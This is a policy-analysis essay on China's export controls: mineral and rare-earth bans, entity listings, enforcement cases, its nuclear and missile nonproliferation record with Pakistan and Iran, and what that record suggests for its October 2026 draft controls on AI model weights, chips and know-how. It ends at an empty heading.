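In August 2023, China began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. It tightened its controls on graphite that December, and in September 2024 it added antimony, which is used in batteries and weapons. These controls applied to exports to every country.

The December 2024 notice had two parts, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains. The first banned all dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. The second generally banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to any buyer in the United States, and required stricter checks on graphite.

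In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths. In October it announced much wider controls. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), they covered five more rare earths, some processing equipment and technology, and certain lithium battery and graphite materials. For the first time, China also claimed control over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

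Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea soon afterwards, and in November 2025 China suspended the October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, the Ministry of Commerce extended it until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the extension as part of a wider suspension of tariffs and other trade measures while the two governments negotiate.

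China separately suspended its ban on selling metals to the United States in November 2025 and, on 24 November 2026, extended that suspension for another two months. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) linked the extension to a meeting between Xi and Trump the week before.

| Control | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
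| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Tighter graphite licensing | December 2023 | In force |
| Licences for antimony | September 2024 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials for all American buyers | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
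| Five more rare earths, related technology, battery materials and foreign-made products | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Even with the suspensions, China still controls exports through licensing. An American company can buy antimony again, for example, but its Chinese supplier needs a licence, which the ministry can refuse without announcing a new ban.

### Bans on named foreign companies

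China has also often used the controlled-party list. On 22 June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce banned dual-use exports to ten American companies and ordered exporters to stop any shipments already under way. The ban also prohibits people in other countries from passing Chinese dual-use items to them. The Pentagon had just added the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu and the carmaker BYD to a list of firms accused of helping China's military. The ministry called the ban a response to the "egregious act" of adding Chinese companies to that list, according to ARY News' *China sanctions 10 US firms over Pentagon blacklist* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

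Some of the ten companies make military equipment, such as drones and armoured vehicles, and any government might refuse to supply a rival's arms makers. The list also includes MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which compete with China in producing rare earths. The formal announcement, summarised in Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), still gives "non-proliferation and other international obligations" as one of its purposes. It is hard to see which obligation would require China to stop supplying an American mining company. The United States is already a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so selling to its arms makers would not spread nuclear weapons to a new country.

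Japan and the European Union have faced similar measures. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and to anyone else who might use them to strengthen Japan's armed forces. In February it put 40 Japanese organisations on its controlled-party and watch lists (Jiang and Xiong, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*, 2026). In July the commerce ministry banned dual-use exports to 14 European organisations, including universities, after the EU sanctioned 14 organisations from China and Hong Kong. The ministry presented the ban as a response to the EU's decision, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

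China could use the same list against buyers for weapons programmes. The Shahid Bagheri group, which makes Iran's solid-fuel missiles, would seem to qualify easily, since the regulation covers buyers that use dual-use goods to make delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. By listing the group, China would tell every Chinese exporter not to deal with it, and exporters could no longer plausibly claim not to know what it does. There is no public sign that China has listed it or any other Iranian or Pakistani missile maker.

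### Who China has punished

Chinese authorities have published very few penalties for helping foreign weapons programmes. The earliest were fines against two unnamed companies in May 2004. China Daily's *2 firms fined for violating missile rules* (2004) put the fines at "millions of yuan". Between 2006 and 2008 China announced at least three more export control cases, against companies whose names suggest they sold chemicals or chemical equipment.

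The Wisconsin Project's *Proliferation to and from China Over Four Decades* found "very few instances of export enforcement by the Chinese government" since 2000. Lincy told a congressional commission in 2021 that Beijing's response to the private trade was "(at best) passive". The United States imposed most of the best-documented penalties, and Chinese officials have sometimes resented them. The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016) describes an early 2015 workshop on export controls at which Chinese industrialists applauded a Chinese official who criticised the United States for prosecuting Chinese citizens.

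The first published penalties under the new law had no obvious connection with weapons programmes either. Between September 2021 and April 2022, one customs office in the port of Tianjin punished seven companies for exporting without a licence. According to China Justice Observer's *How China Customs Enforces the Export Control Law* (2022), nearly all the cases involved artificial graphite that the exporters had declared as another carbon product. They may simply have misclassified it. The office set every fine below the legal minimum and confiscated no income.

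China became much tougher once it began restricting minerals. In December 2025 a Shenzhen court sentenced 27 people in six antimony smuggling cases (Chen, 2025, *Shenzhen court sentences 27 for smuggling antimony ingots*). The main offender, Wang Wubin, received 12 years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan, or about $142,000. The other sentences ranged from four months' detention to five years in prison. The group smuggled more than 166 tons of antimony, of which customs seized 96 tons (Caixin, 2025, *China Jails Critical Mineral Smugglers for Up to 12 years*).

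| Published case | Goods | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed companies, May 2004 | Goods covered by the missile export rules | Fines of "millions of yuan" |
| Seven companies, 2021 to 2022 | Mostly artificial graphite | Fines below the legal minimum |
| Wang Wubin and 26 others, December 2025 | More than 166 tons of antimony | Prison or detention, up to 12 years |

The Shenzhen court convicted Wang of smuggling goods whose import or export the state prohibits, a charge that is not specific to minerals. According to *China's Export Control for Dual-Use Items*, published on the legal information site Mondaq, anyone who exports controlled goods without a licence can face this charge. The sentence is more than five years if the goods weigh over 100 tons or are worth over 1 million yuan. Prosecutors could therefore seek a long sentence for a trader who illegally sold less than $150,000 worth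 of listed missile parts.

Mineral cases may produce more convictions partly because they are easier to prove. Customs can weigh and test antimony, which is a listed product, but to punish the sale of an ordinary machine under the catch-all clause, prosecutors must show what the exporter knew or should have known about the buyer. China might also stop weapons-related deals quietly to avoid embarrassment, as it did in 1998 with a proposed sale of chemicals to Iran. Neither explanation fits every case. The sodium perchlorate that Iranian ships reportedly collected at Gaolan in 2026 was also a bulk cargo, and the missile parts dealer Karl Lee had been under public American sanctions for years.

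Officials have also continued to improve enforcement for minerals. The 2020 law lets anyone report a suspected violation, but in June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce added a scheme specifically for strategic minerals to "crack down on violations", according to the translation in Sinocism's *MOFCOM Announcement No. 26 of 2026* (2026). Customs offices also now regularly publish large fines. *Six Compliance Signals Reflected in Customs Administrative Penalties for High-value Cases* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, counted 17 penalties of at least 300,000 yuan in one month that spring, some for export control violations.

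In 2015 an American official could still say that China lacked the bureaucratic capacity to control dual-use exports. That explanation is much less convincing now that China can trace how its rare earths are used abroad and jail a smuggling ring. It may still know less about Iranian buyers than about its own mines, but it now has the law, staff and investigative powers to find out more.

### Two readings of the law

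Chinese officials present the law as completing a system that China built to meet its international duties. In the 2021 white paper, the government says that it does not help any country develop weapons of mass destruction. It lists the treaties and groups that China has joined, and reports that around 30,000 people a year attend training on export controls. It also says that officials have checked on users of controlled chemicals in Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan and other countries. An appendix to the November 2025 white paper groups export control laws with nonproliferation laws, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*.

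Outside lawyers gave this view some support in the law's first years. The legal directory Chambers found in *China Export Controls, Sanctions and Customs Supervision (2022)* that most items on China's dual-use lists came from international nonproliferation lists. In *China's Export Control White Paper and Its Attitude Toward Foreign Sanctions Compliance*, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted the 2021 white paper's strong criticism of discriminatory unilateral controls and inferred that China was unlikely to adopt unilateral controls as extensive as those of the United States. Within four years, however, China claimed authority over foreign products that contained its rare earths.

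The other reading is that the law is mainly a means of economic pressure. In its 2021 white paper, the government had warned countries not to use export controls to disrupt "global industrial and supply chains", which China's bans on metals and rare earths risked doing. The government has also treated some of the controls as something to trade. When it extended the suspension of the metals ban in November 2026, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Ministry of Commerce's academy, told the Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

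China argues that the United States started it. Washington has restricted semiconductor sales to Chinese companies for years, and Article 48 of the law explicitly allows a response. Zhou also said that China's controls help protect its national security. That claim has some merit, because rare earth magnets are used in missiles and a country has an obvious interest in not arming a rival. But these arguments concern China's own security and its dispute with Washington, and have little to do with preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

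The economic reading therefore fits most of the measures since 2023 better, but the nonproliferation clauses still give China a stronger legal basis for stopping a missile shipment than it had in 2002. China's choice of which measures to suspend also helps to distinguish the two purposes. During trade talks, it twice lifted the ban on selling metals to ordinary American buyers, but both times it kept the ban on selling dual-use items to the American military.

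## Why China tightened its controls when it did

China usually tightened its controls when the United States had something to offer or withhold. American pressure explains the dates of China's promises fairly well, but it is less good at explaining which ones China kept. The eight cases compare as follows:

| Case | Outside pressure or reward | What China promised | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
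| Uranium and a bomb design for Pakistan, early 1980s | Access to American reactors | 1984: not to help other countries develop nuclear weapons | Nobody has documented a later transfer of either | Reported help to uninspected nuclear plants |
| M-11 missiles for Pakistan | Sanctions, waivers and satellite launches | 1992, 1994 and 2000: to follow the MTCR guidelines, export no complete missiles of that class, then give no help "in any way" | Sales of complete missiles | Parts, factory equipment and know-how |
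| Ring magnets for Pakistan, 1994 to 1995 | Threat to American export financing | 1996: no assistance to unsafeguarded facilities | Apparently, large-scale state help | Contacts, and supplies from a company that Washington listed in 2025 |
| Nuclear projects in Iran | American reactors and a presidential summit | 1997: no new projects | Two power reactors and a conversion plant | Two small permitted projects; later, sales by traders |
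| Missiles for Iran | Technology controls, the 1997 summit and sanctions | 1997: no more of certain anti-ship missiles | Sales of finished missiles | Parts, materials and propellant chemicals |
| Reactors for Pakistan | Membership of the NSG | 2004: full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale | No sale to Pakistan | Five more reactors |
| Bid to join the MTCR | Possible membership; sanctions | 2002 and 2004: a control list and adherence to the guidelines | Little that outsiders can see | Missile items for Pakistan and Iran |
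| Export Control Law, 2020 | American technology restrictions, but no known bargain | Licensing and a catch-all control, written into law | Some mineral exports | Missile materials for Iran |

Most of the trade that stopped was in large items that a few state companies handled, such as complete missiles and the reactors for Iran. The trade that continued was either in smaller goods or with Pakistan.

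### American incentives and penalties

Medeiros, who interviewed more than 70 Chinese and American officials and scholars, argues that US policy best explains the main changes between 1980 and 2001. Without American pressure, he thinks, China would probably not have made its missile pledges or banned new nuclear cooperation with Iran. He argues that the United States only sped up other changes that had already begun, including joining the IAEA and the Zangger Committee, issuing export regulations and making the May 1996 pledge. He finds no American influence on China's decision to join the NPT.

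The M-11 and Iran cases support him well. China made its missile pledges in exchange for waivers, and it gave up nuclear sales to Iran that the NPT allowed. No other government pressed China nearly as hard as the United States did, and as of 2002 no other had imposed sanctions over Chinese missile exports. But Washington may deserve less credit for China's cancelled sale of M-9 missiles to Syria. Medeiros thinks that Israel, which had a substantial arms trade with China, probably helped persuade Beijing to cancel it.

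China's missile pledges, on which Medeiros sees the strongest American influence, are also among those it kept least well. He explains this by three conditions inside China: whether officials accepted that a type of export was wrong, whether the government could control the exporters, and what else China wanted from the buyer. By the 1990s Chinese officials increasingly accepted the case against spreading nuclear weapons, and the nuclear industry was small and centralised. Few officials thought missiles deserved special treatment, and the aerospace industry was bigger and harder to supervise. Medeiros concludes that the American tools that still worked would produce "Chinese policy changes of unreliable sustainability".

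These conditions make his theory more realistic but also harder to disprove, because some combination of pressure and conditions will fit almost any outcome. He acknowledges that he could not determine from the public evidence whether larger incentives produced larger changes.

Bargaining with Washington explains the cases after 2001 less well. According to Yuan, Washington offered China satellite launches in 1998 in return for joining the MTCR, and China declined. It then applied in 2004 without any comparable public offer. The 2002 missile control list did come from a bargain, since China had promised it in November 2000. The 2020 law does not look like part of one. American restrictions on technology sales to China probably influenced it more than any reward did, because the law provides for countermeasures against such restrictions. Medeiros had already found that US plans for missile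 defence made China less willing to cooperate on arms control.

### Promises kept to the letter

Some of the record suggests that China made narrow promises to Washington and then interpreted them as narrowly as it could. Gill and Medeiros give several examples from Iran in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. After assuring the United States in 1988 that it would stop exporting Silkworm missiles, China helped Iran develop its own version. In December 1997, two months after the summit at which China gave up new nuclear projects in Iran, a Foreign Ministry official implied in an interview that China could still resume nuclear exports there.

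China also relied on literal readings in its arguments about the M-11's advertised range and a 2003 reactor agreement with Pakistan. Literalism doesn't explain the missile parts that reached Pakistan in 2001, because the pledge of 2000 ruled out any such help. It also explains little about why China made a promise in the first place.

In *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, Gallagher (2019) argues that China has put more value on broad declarations of intent, while the United States has wanted specific limits and detailed verification. She cites a group of American and Chinese experts who found that, in Chinese culture, obligations depend more on the general state of a relationship than on the details of a contract.

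If so, we would expect China to make concessions when relations were improving and neglect them when relations soured. The 1997 bargain over Iran fits the first expectation, since China made it largely for the sake of the summit. The M-11 dispute fits badly, because Chinese officials defended that sale with arguments about the missile's range and payload that were at least as legalistic as the Americans' own.

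### Reputation, specialists and security

Gill and Medeiros connect China's more cooperative policy in the early 1990s with its effort to escape isolation after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Yuan adds that three events made it awkward for China to stay outside the NPT: the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the exposure of a Chinese reactor sale to Algeria and France's decision to join the treaty.

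However, Medeiros argued in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001) that Tiananmen affected the timing of China's accession to the treaty and little else. China announced its decision in August 1991 during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first by the leader of a major Western-aligned economy since the crackdown. But Chinese officials had been debating membership well before 1989. They were encouraged by progress in US-Soviet arms control and by growing support for the treaty among developing countries. This supports Gallagher's view that China cooperates when other countries seem to be moving towards its own ideas about security, rather than because it has learned to think like the United States.

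The best evidence that concern for its reputation influenced China comes from outside the eight cases. In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which limited its own weapons programme. Japan had frozen grants to China over its tests, Central Asian governments had protested, and after January 1996 China was the only country still testing. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's image as a responsible power was at stake, and the leadership sided with it against the military, which wanted more tests.

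Missile exports never attracted that kind of worldwide criticism. China may have joined the NSG partly because it wanted a good reputation, but it still sold reactors to Pakistan, which most of the group's members considered a breach of China's commitments.

Some scholars say the difference arose because China supports treaties open to everyone and distrusts supplier groups that choose their own members. This explanation fits the 1990s, when China joined the NPT but stayed out of the NSG. It weakened in 2004, when China joined the NSG and applied to the MTCR.

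China also gained more arms control specialists. From the early 1980s Stanford University hosted scholars from Chinese military and foreign policy institutes, and some of the Chinese who trained abroad later set up research programmes at home. Medeiros estimated that by 2001 China had three to four times as many specialists as 20 years earlier. The Foreign Ministry created an arms control department in 1997, while the rest of the ministry was shrinking. The timing fits the regulations of 1997 and 1998 and the missile list of 2002, all of which required technical knowledge.

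But specialists had influence only when other officials heeded their advice. When the Foreign Ministry raised concerns about arms sales in the 1980s, officials at the army's trading company, Poly Technologies, reportedly replied that their main task was earning money for China's modernisation and that it was "wrong to sacrifice the number one mission for the sake of foreign affairs". Specialists can also help a government find exemptions. China's defence of its reactor sales to Pakistan, for example, depends on detailed knowledge of the NSG's rules.

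China has security reasons to oppose some kinds of proliferation. Yuan notes that a nuclear-armed North Korea could lead South Korea and Japan to seek nuclear weapons too, and that North Korean missile tests encouraged Japan to work on missile defence. China helped calm the North Korean nuclear crisis of the 1990s and quietly urged the North not to test missiles. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, China and the United States together drafted the UN Security Council resolution that condemned the tests.

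None of the eight cases involved a buyer that threatened China, so this motive explains China's general support for nonproliferation better than any particular cancellation. The anti-ship missiles for Iran may be a partial exception. In 1996, American officials told China's defence minister, Chi Haotian, that such weapons could endanger the Gulf oil on which China increasingly depended. Chi said China would consider the point, and the sales stopped the following year, though the summit was probably a bigger reason than the risk to oil.

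### Why Pakistan differs from Iran

China cancelled its main nuclear projects in Iran but went on building reactors in Pakistan and did not stop its companies from supplying Pakistani missile makers. In *Chinese-Pakistani Nuclear/Missile Ties and Balance of Power Politics*, Paul (2003) attributes the Pakistani trade to China's rivalry with India. A strong Pakistan forces India to prepare for war on two fronts and to spend money on its western border that it might otherwise spend competing with China. It also encourages other countries to see India as Pakistan's rival rather than China's equal. Paul cites the political scientist Robert Ross, who compared China's relationship with Pakistan to America's with Israel.

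Iran was useful to China in the 1990s as a customer and a source of oil, but it did not protect China from anyone. Yuan thought that China's motives in Pakistan were more strategic than commercial. In Iran, China had been willing to give up reactor sales to improve relations with Washington. Washington could offer China something worth more than the profit from a reactor, but little that would make up for a weaker Pakistan. The United States was also selling arms to Taiwan, which Beijing considered a much more direct threat to China than any that Pakistan might pose to American interests.

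Paul's theory accounts for the reactors particularly well. He predicted that China would court Pakistan more intensely if the United States and India formed an alliance against China. The two countries stopped short of an alliance, but China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan within weeks of India's NSG exemption in 2008.

China's help with Pakistan's nuclear weapons apparently declined while the rivalry with India continued, which seems at first to count against the theory. Paul argues that by the late 1990s Pakistan had a working nuclear force and no longer needed much assistance. That is plausible, and it means the 1996 pledge may deserve less credit than American officials gave it, because China may have promised to stop when there was little left to supply.

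The policy may also have hurt China. India's prime minister justified the 1998 nuclear tests to President Clinton partly by pointing to Chinese support for Pakistan's weapons. Paul argues that the transfers encouraged India to build up its forces and move closer to the United States, both of which China wanted to prevent.

The contrast with Iran is less sharp than it was in 1997. Chinese companies never stopped selling Iran missile parts, and in 2002 Medeiros already saw China's strategic interest in Iran growing. China was willing to give up projects in Iran when it expected better relations with Washington in return. It has much less reason to do so if it expects American sanctions and technology restrictions whatever it does.

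### Whether China cannot or will not stop private suppliers

The argument that China lacked the capacity to control its exporters was strongest around 2000. Trade reforms had created thousands of small and medium-sized companies that dealt directly with foreign buyers. Gill and Medeiros found that the government did not have the resources to tell all of these companies about the new rules, and feared that companies would treat export laws as general guidance rather than orders. In 1998 and 1999 the government abolished the committee that coordinated arms exports and split five defence industries into ten corporations, leaving it unclear who was responsible for what.

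Even within the Foreign Ministry, one department could be unaware of what another was doing. According to a former ministry official whom Gill and Medeiros cite, the American department had received a draft of the MTCR guidelines without knowing that another part of the ministry was helping to negotiate the sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia.

Paul doubts that this explains much. He accepts that a company might occasionally act alone, but thinks it very unlikely that companies could break China's commitments for years, in such a sensitive area of policy, without the central government knowing. Yuan suggests that China may also have sometimes chosen not to enforce its rules, to gain leverage over American missile defence plans or to retaliate for arms sales to Taiwan. There is some evidence for this. Medeiros reported in 2001 that worries about missile defence had apparently led China to export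 missile technology more actively, especially to South Asia.

The Congressional Research Service quotes Vann Van Diepen's 2017 remark that 20 years of neglect "becomes a choice," a view that falls between these two positions. His argument is about China's priorities, so he did not need to show that anyone in Beijing had ordered a shipment. China's prosecutions of antimony smugglers have strengthened his argument.

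Those prosecutions do not prove that China could catch every trader in missile parts, which are harder to identify. But adding a known Iranian or Pakistani missile maker to the list of banned buyers would take very little administrative capacity, and China has apparently never done so.

### The Yinhe and China's case against the rules

Chinese officials have good reason to distrust American accusations. In late July 1993 US intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. "We thought this was solid gold intelligence," an American diplomat recalled in an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst 2018). Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, had lost patience with China and insisted on acting.

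American ships and aircraft tracked the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf while US diplomats spent days persuading Gulf governments to let it dock for a search. Saudi officials then led an inspection of its roughly 600 containers at the port of Dammam. During the search, the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted a Chinese statement that neither of the suspected chemicals was on board. China was right, and the State Department admitted that the inspection had found no evidence of either chemical and called the inconvenience "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

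In the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*, James Lilley, the former US ambassador to China, said, "We looked like a bunch of Keystone Kops." The article said someone might have thrown the chemicals overboard, but it seems more likely that the intelligence was wrong. In May 1997 the United States sanctioned five Chinese individuals and three companies, one of them in Hong Kong, for knowingly helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. The general suspicion was therefore not absurd, but later sales by other people do not show that the claim about this ship was true.

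The search of the Yinhe ended less than two weeks after Washington imposed its second round of sanctions over the M-11. The case was unusual because outsiders could open the containers and check. Some American findings that nobody could test this way may also be mistaken. But Chinese denials have a poor record too. Medeiros notes that China denied transfers to Algeria, Iran and Pakistan, then sometimes reluctantly admitted them or changed its policy.

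China also accuses the United States of enforcing the rules selectively. Chinese officials complained that Washington presented its own interests, such as limiting Iran's military power in the Gulf, as the world's. Medeiros partly supports them, noting that many disputes arose from the requirements of American law rather than from international opposition.

China can criticize how the United States treated Pakistan. In 2002, reports emerged that Pakistan had given North Korea uranium enrichment technology in return for missiles. According to Paul, American law required sanctions, but the Bush administration declined to impose them because it needed Pakistan's help against Al-Qaeda. China can also point out that it signed the nuclear test ban treaty, which the US Senate refused to ratify. These are fair criticisms of American policy, but they do not release China from its own promises.

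Since 2021 China has used the United Nations to press its complaint about the supplier groups. That December the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, and another the following year. In them the Assembly expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged governments not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The United States and most of its allies voted against both resolutions.

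China has a point that most of the developing countries that buy peaceful nuclear technology have no vote in the NSG or the MTCR, even though the NPT protects its members' access to that technology. But China can block changes in the NSG, and it requires licenses for gallium and graphite exports even when the buyers are civilian and in developing countries.

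## What the record suggests about controls on the spread of AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, its broadest attempt so far to limit the spread of advanced AI models, chips and know-how to other states and groups. The proposal would ban exports of AI tools that write malicious software, but Chinese companies could still publish most of their models for anyone to download. It is a domestic rule, not a promise to another government. No agreement on the spread of AI exists yet, so we can only infer what the nuclear and missile cases suggest about AI, and the inference is stronger for some kinds of transfer than for others.

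### What a control would have to cover

Advanced AI can spread in four main ways. The most direct is through a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Companies that release open-weight models let anyone download the weights. A country can also buy the chips needed to train its own models, or hire or learn from people who know how to train them. Finally, a foreign customer can use a model over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API) that connects the customer's software to the model, while the developer keeps the weights.

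| What spreads | What a control would ask of China | China's proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To license releases and transfers, and refuse some | Bans or licences for listed technology; near-automatic licences for open-source releases |
| Chips and computing power | To license sales and check buyers | Covers some chip designs and large computing clusters |
| Training know-how | To control technical help, patents and company sales | Exporters must already register transfers of listed technology, including foreign takeovers |
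| Remote access | To make developers check and cut off customers | Outside the controls |

Model weights are roughly comparable to a finished missile, and chips and know-how to the factory equipment and technical help that Pakistan received. Remote access to a model has no close parallel in the earlier cases, because an AI developer can cut off a customer at any time, while a missile exporter loses control of the missile on delivery.

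### China's rules so far

Most of China's AI controls are in a catalogue of technologies separate from the control lists under the 2020 Export Control Law. The catalogue bans the export of "prohibited" technologies and requires a licence for "restricted" ones, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. Exporters do not need a licence for other technologies but must register the contract. Exporting means moving technology out of China through trade, investment or cooperation.

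In August 2020 China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the restricted category of its technology export catalogue. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Under the new rule ByteDance needed a Chinese licence to hand over the algorithm, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. Later revisions covered other industries, including battery materials and gallium extraction.

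One of China's rare earth announcements of October 2025 required case-by-case approval for exports of rare earths used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. The rule controlled materials for AI rather than models, and China has suspended it along with others. Pillsbury, an American law firm, advised companies to prepare for the suspended rules to return.

Beijing has also intervened in the sale of AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Manus develops AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Ministry of Commerce then began reviewing whether the deal complied with China's technology export rules. In the TikTok and Manus cases, China was trying to keep valuable technology from American buyers, and nobody suggested that either buyer wanted to build weapons.

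### The proposal of October 2026

The October proposal grew out of months of private discussion. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models since June, with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the talks covered models the companies had not yet released.

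The draft list covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries, invited public comments until 15 November. It also introduced a temporary registration requirement that took effect at once and lasts until the ministries adopt a final list. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the Ministry of Commerce its recipient, destination, purpose and approximate value. The requirement applies to sales of patents, licences for use abroad and foreign takeovers of the technology's Chinese owner. A deal like Meta's purchase of Manus would seem to fall under it if the technology were still in China.

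Some entries in China's draft export control list are meant to protect Chinese secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve the armed forces, core government work or critical infrastructure. Other entries, such as solar panel manufacturing and cell therapies, protect a commercial lead. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that updating the list helps prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

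The entries on hacking come closest to nonproliferation. China would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code and require licences for technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. In an interview (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such tools against critical infrastructure, which could endanger humanity as well as China. The spokesperson also said China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control.

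This language is much closer to the logic of the NPT than anything in China's controls on antimony or rare earths. But the ministry's main examples are attacks on Chinese government, defence and infrastructure systems. China has more reason to enforce rules that protect its own networks than rules that protect other countries, so the hacking controls may be more reliable than its missile pledges were.

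### Open-weight releases

The draft treats publishing a model as an export but makes approval very easy. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) quote the ministry as saying that companies releasing AI technology as open source will get automatic licences, in effect as soon as they file the paperwork. Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad or have their chips made there get similar treatment. Technology that is already public needs no licence.

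Officials can therefore stop an open-weight model only before its first release. Early signs suggest that they do not intend to do so often. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company had immediately confirmed this. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), the account also said that AI companies could continue business "as usual". Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available to download in the same period, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported.

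The review could still block some exports despite the two quick approvals. The models may have contained nothing that China wanted to restrict, and the government had reason to reassure its best-known AI companies first. According to the CCTV-linked account, China would ban exports of models trained on "core data", its legal category for the data most vital to national security, and would restrict models of any size trained on "important data".

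It is less clear how the hacking controls would apply to general-purpose models, and the ministry's explanation does not settle the question. A model that is good at writing and repairing software may also be good at finding ways to break into it. If officials treat such a model as restricted technology, they might have to refuse it a licence even though thousands of businesses want to download it. Exempting it as a general product would leave one of the easiest ways for hacking ability to spread outside the controls.

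Beijing has commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep approving model releases, especially if it wants Chinese technology to become a world standard. Helped by low prices, Chinese models have won foreign users since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao 2026) cites a Stanford University index that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, based on ratings from the site Arena.

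China also argues that developing countries deserve access to AI, as it has long argued about nuclear technology. The commerce ministry's spokesperson combined the warning about diffusion with support for "Global South" countries that want to build up their AI capabilities. Beijing would find it awkward to tell those countries that its best models are now too dangerous to share. It could still refuse to share a few, much as it supports peaceful nuclear trade but accepts limits on enrichment technology.

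### What carries over from missiles and reactors

The gap between China's missile export rules and its enforcement of them is the most obvious warning for AI controls. The AI registration system could have the same problem, because it relies on the exporter to say what the technology is and who will get it. A trader who knows that the buyer is suspect has a strong incentive not to comply.

How much this matters depends on who the exporter is. Only a few Chinese companies can build models near the frontier. They are mostly private, but officials know who they are and can call them to a meeting, as they did this summer. In that respect they are more like China's nuclear industry in the 1990s than the traders who sell missile parts to Iran. If one of these companies released a model that Beijing had forbidden it to, the government could not convincingly say that it had too many exporters to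 watch.

Chips and technical help are more like missile parts. A broker can resell chips, an engineer can advise a foreign client, and a small company can adapt an existing model for a buyer. Unless China felt threatened by the buyer, it might well do no better at stopping AI brokers who supply a foreign weapons programme than it has at stopping the traders who supply Iran.

The second warning is that China may make exceptions for some partners, as it did for Pakistan but not for Iran. The October proposal already favours members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. The ministry promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports among them when the exports serve capacity building, technology sharing or joint rule-making.

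Easier terms for members are not necessarily a loophole. The United States also gives its allies easier terms in export licensing, and training officials in a poor country to use AI is very different from helping an army use it. But the NSG dispute over Pakistan's reactors suggests that it is worth asking early what an exemption covers.

The definition of an "export" could cause similar trouble. According to Xie and Huang, a company needs a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad, but needs none to offer the model through an API, website or app, or to supply a lightweight version that runs on the customer's own device. If China promised not to "export" its most capable models and used this definition, a foreign weapons laboratory could still use one over the internet. China could then say it had kept its word, as it did when it argued that the M-11's advertised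 range put the missile outside the MTCR.

An agreement on AI exports could reasonably leave out remote access. The developer keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can close an account, and licensing every foreign user would be impractical. But someone would still have to check the users, so the agreement would need a separate rule on which customers a developer must refuse.

China's AI rules are stricter about old contracts than its practice has been with Pakistan's reactors. The October announcement requires companies to register AI exports that they have begun but not completed. However, companies only have to inform the ministry, and this requirement does not show that officials would stop a deal already under way.

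### Where the comparison fails

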